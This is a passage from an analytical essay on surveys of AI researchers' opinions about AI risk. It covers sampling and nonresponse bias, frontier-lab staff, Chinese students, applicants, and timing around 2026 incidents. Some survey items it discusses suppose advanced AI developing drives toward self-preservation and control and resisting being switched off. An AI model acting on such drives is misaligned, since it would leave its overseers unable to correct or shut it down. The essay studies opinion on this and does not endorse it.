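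The much larger AI Impacts surveys show no consistent gap between academia and industry. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* divides the 2022 answers by respondents' workplace. Academics were more concerned about existential risk in general, but industry staff were more concerned about people being unable to control AI. Each version of the question had only about 150 answers, so these opposite results may be due to chance. In 2023, with many more answers, both groups had a median of 5%.

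Other differences between groups have been modest or unstable. In 2022, researchers who took their first degree in North America were the most pessimistic about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2023, the median answer to the questions about extinction or disempowerment was 10% among those who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America and Europe. More experienced researchers seem slightly less concerned. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of people with at least 20 years in their field gave an "extremely bad" outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

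### Does learning about the risks raise concern?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field's abstract describes the 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, which makes it sound more obscure than it was. More respondents, 47%, knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

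People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with that term, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. This is plausible, because a researcher who has never met the argument about intermediate aims may assume that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off, and learning the argument would give her a reason to worry. But the worry could also come first, since someone who is already worried is more likely to read about the subject and learn its vocabulary.

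Respondents who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The seven safety researchers could have produced much of this correlation, since they know the terms from their work and chose that work because of the risk. If their familiarity was 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, they alone would create a correlation of about −0.16.

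Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least 30% of respondents therefore accepted something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term well.

Other evidence gives Field's explanation little support. His randomly assigned readings barely changed anyone's views, although a few pages are much less than a course. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability given to extinction or disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little about them, which is lower but not near zero.

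A correlation can't establish Field's argument or its reverse, that concern comes from not understanding how the systems work. The most concerned respondents did know slightly less about practical machine learning than the others, but that doesn't show why they were concerned. A better test would be to offer a full course on AI safety to a random half of the students who applied for it, then compare the two halves a year later.

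### The researchers who did not reply

A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that many AI researchers are unconcerned about the risks and may not have opened the survey. If so, its respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole.

AI Impacts anticipated this problem from the start. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017), Grace explains that the first invitations were deliberately vague, describing the subject as something like "progress in the field", and that they offered money for a reply. She published the answers of 355 researchers on whether HLMI would turn out well. Nearly four times as many people had not answered, and she had no way of knowing their views.

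In 2023 the team checked which groups were less likely to reply by comparing public information about 369 randomly chosen respondents and 589 randomly chosen non-respondents. Industry staff were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

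These imbalances probably had little effect on the 2023 risk estimates. Industry staff and academics gave the same median. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of the people invited. More respondents from Asia would probably have raised the estimates slightly, since researchers who had studied there gave higher ones.

However, the team could look up only facts such as a person's employer and citations, not what she thought about extinction, so their evidence on opinions is indirect. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and nearly everyone who began answering finished the survey. AI Impacts argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they disliked such questions, many others would have quit on reaching them. This is reasonable,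 although the $50 gave annoyed people a reason to finish.

Unusually worried volunteers do not explain the headline figure. AI Impacts' best evidence for this comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, and worry about AI can hardly have drawn them to the survey. But researchers who find the subject ridiculous may have refused to take part, as Thomas Dietterich did after reading the questions. A very small informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that people's opinions might explain about a tenth of refusals.

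The response rate fell to 10% in December 2024. Of those who responded, 51% saw at least a 10% risk. The table shows what share of all researchers would be "concerned", meaning they would put the risk at 10% or more, under different assumptions.

| How likely concerned researchers were to reply, compared with others | Share of all researchers who were concerned |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
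| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |

In 2023, response rates mostly differed between demographic groups by no more than a factor of about two. If opinions had a similar effect on who replied, the true share behind "half of AI researchers" could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, but not a tiny minority. For the true share to be 10%, concerned researchers would have to have been more than nine times as likely to reply as everyone else. About half of them would have replied, compared with one in 20 of the others, even though the invitation was probably as vague as those of earlier rounds.

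A vague invitation may work less well each time, though, because more people recognise the surveys. This seems to have done little harm between 2016 and 2023, when the response rate fell from about 20% to 15% but the median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%. In 2024, estimates of extinction or disempowerment rose slightly while the response rate fell to its lowest level, so some of the rise could come from a change in who replied.

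Selection also happens before anyone sends an invitation, because people who think AI is a dead end probably don't choose to work on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This optimism doesn't necessarily make respondents less worried, since people who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason both to hope for great benefits and to fear a catastrophe.

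### Staff of frontier AI companies

The 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, as Portfolio reports. Even a 100% reply rate would not fix this, because many of these researchers publish too little to be invited.

Their absence matters little for the average opinion of AI researchers. Suppose they make up 5% of the field and the 2024 survey missed them all. Even if every one of them wanted slower progress, adding them would raise the share who want it from 34% to only about 37%. Their absence matters much more for judging whether a pause could work, because they are the people who would have to stop. A survey could describe the field accurately and still be a poor guide to what the few leading companies would accept.

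Staff at AI companies may also know things that other researchers do not. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments increasingly to keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If those 17 are right, most conference authors will be judging the risks of systems they have never seen. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but 25 interviews cannot replace a survey of the companies' staff.

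It is hard to guess which way the missing answers from frontier staff would move the results. These staff may be less worried because they chose to build these systems and earn a lot from them, or more worried because they see problems first. Field's industry group is too broad to stand in for them. A survey of frontier staff would need to sample from staff lists or professional networking sites instead of papers, and to protect respondents from their employers.

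### Students and applicants

In April 2024, researchers surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. The students were not necessarily studying AI, but some may work in AI laboratories in the 2030s. According to China Brief's *Survey* (2024), 35% supported and 43% opposed pausing the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months.

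Support among the students was far below the 51% to 69% in the American polls of April 2023, but nationality is only one possible reason. The American polls covered adults of all ages, asked about "some kinds" of AI development, and took place within weeks of the open letter that proposed the pause. The students answered a year later, when the letter was no longer in the news.

The researchers reused Rethink Priorities' exact wording for another question, about worry over AI's effects on daily life. The students seemed more worried than the Americans. About 49% of them had little or no worry, compared with 72% of American adults. A fifth of the students gave a neutral or uncertain answer, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a lack of worry about AI does not seem to fully explain why the students opposed a pause.

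Fear of extinction was not the main reason for supporting a pause either. Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, so at least half of those who supported a pause must have had another reason or been unsure about extinction. The students ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first among AI's risks.

The students may not have felt free to answer honestly. The survey was anonymous, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment. China Brief notes that fear of the state can lead people to give acceptable answers, and that the 85% support for government regulation matched the government's position. The pause question was less openly political, though students might reasonably have worried about opposing Chinese AI development.

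There is less direct evidence on applicants to AI jobs, doctoral places and safety fellowships. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers two surveys of people who were considering or preparing for work in AI safety, but the published results are about careers, not policy. In one, 61 people connected with the AGI Safety Fundamentals course described their next steps, and the vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Those plans don't show whether the respondents would support a pause or turn down work that also made AI more capable.

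AI Safety Support ran the other survey in early 2021. An organiser estimated from the timing of replies that about half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Their shared views might therefore reflect his videos more than what newcomers in general think.

Applicants also have a reason to please whoever will read their answers. An applicant for a safety fellowship might emphasise extinction and say that she would refuse to do capabilities research, then apply to a company the same week and emphasise medical benefits and her enthusiasm for larger models. Both answers could be honest, since most people have several reasons for wanting a job and mention the ones that seem most welcome. Even a list of research interests is ambiguous, because applicants may choose topics they think the programme will fund.

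An independent group could reduce this problem by collecting anonymous answers after all selection decisions were final. A survey could also measure the problem by telling a random half of applicants that the selectors would see their answers and the other half that they would not. Any difference between the halves would show how much applicants adjust their answers to their audience. Accepted applicants would still be an unusual group, so the survey would have to include rejected applicants too.

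### Before and after the summer of 2026

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. The Hugging Face attack and "Pacing the Frontier" came in between. Cybernews asked its questions in October 2026, after both.

Support for slowing or suspending development was about 20 points higher in the Cybernews poll, but the two surveys differ too much for a comparison to show how much the incidents changed opinion, if at all.

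Even an exact repeat of the AI Impacts survey would not isolate the effect of the incidents, because the results would also reflect everything else that had changed since December 2024, including better models and new warnings from company leaders. And if frightening news over the summer made worried researchers more willing to answer a survey about AI, the results would show more concern even if nobody had changed their mind.

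After the release of ChatGPT, researchers expected HLMI sooner, but fewer of them saw a substantial risk of an "extremely bad" outcome.

These shorter forecasts change what a question about the near future means. The combined forecast put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024, so the next five years went from a ninth of the expected wait to more than a quarter of it. A respondent may therefore have become more cautious about the next five years simply because she expects them to matter more.

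Portfolio argues that the warnings of autumn 2026 reflect doubts that researchers had expressed for years, not just a media panic. The AI Impacts answers support this, and their age helps, because researchers who answered in December 2024 could not have been reacting to the Hugging Face attack.

Measuring how much the attack changed opinion would require a survey that was already running when it happened. An organisation could randomly divide its list of researchers into 12 groups and invite a different group each month to answer the same questions. After an unexpected incident, it could compare the groups invited before and after it, which would differ little except in the date and, possibly, in who chose to reply.
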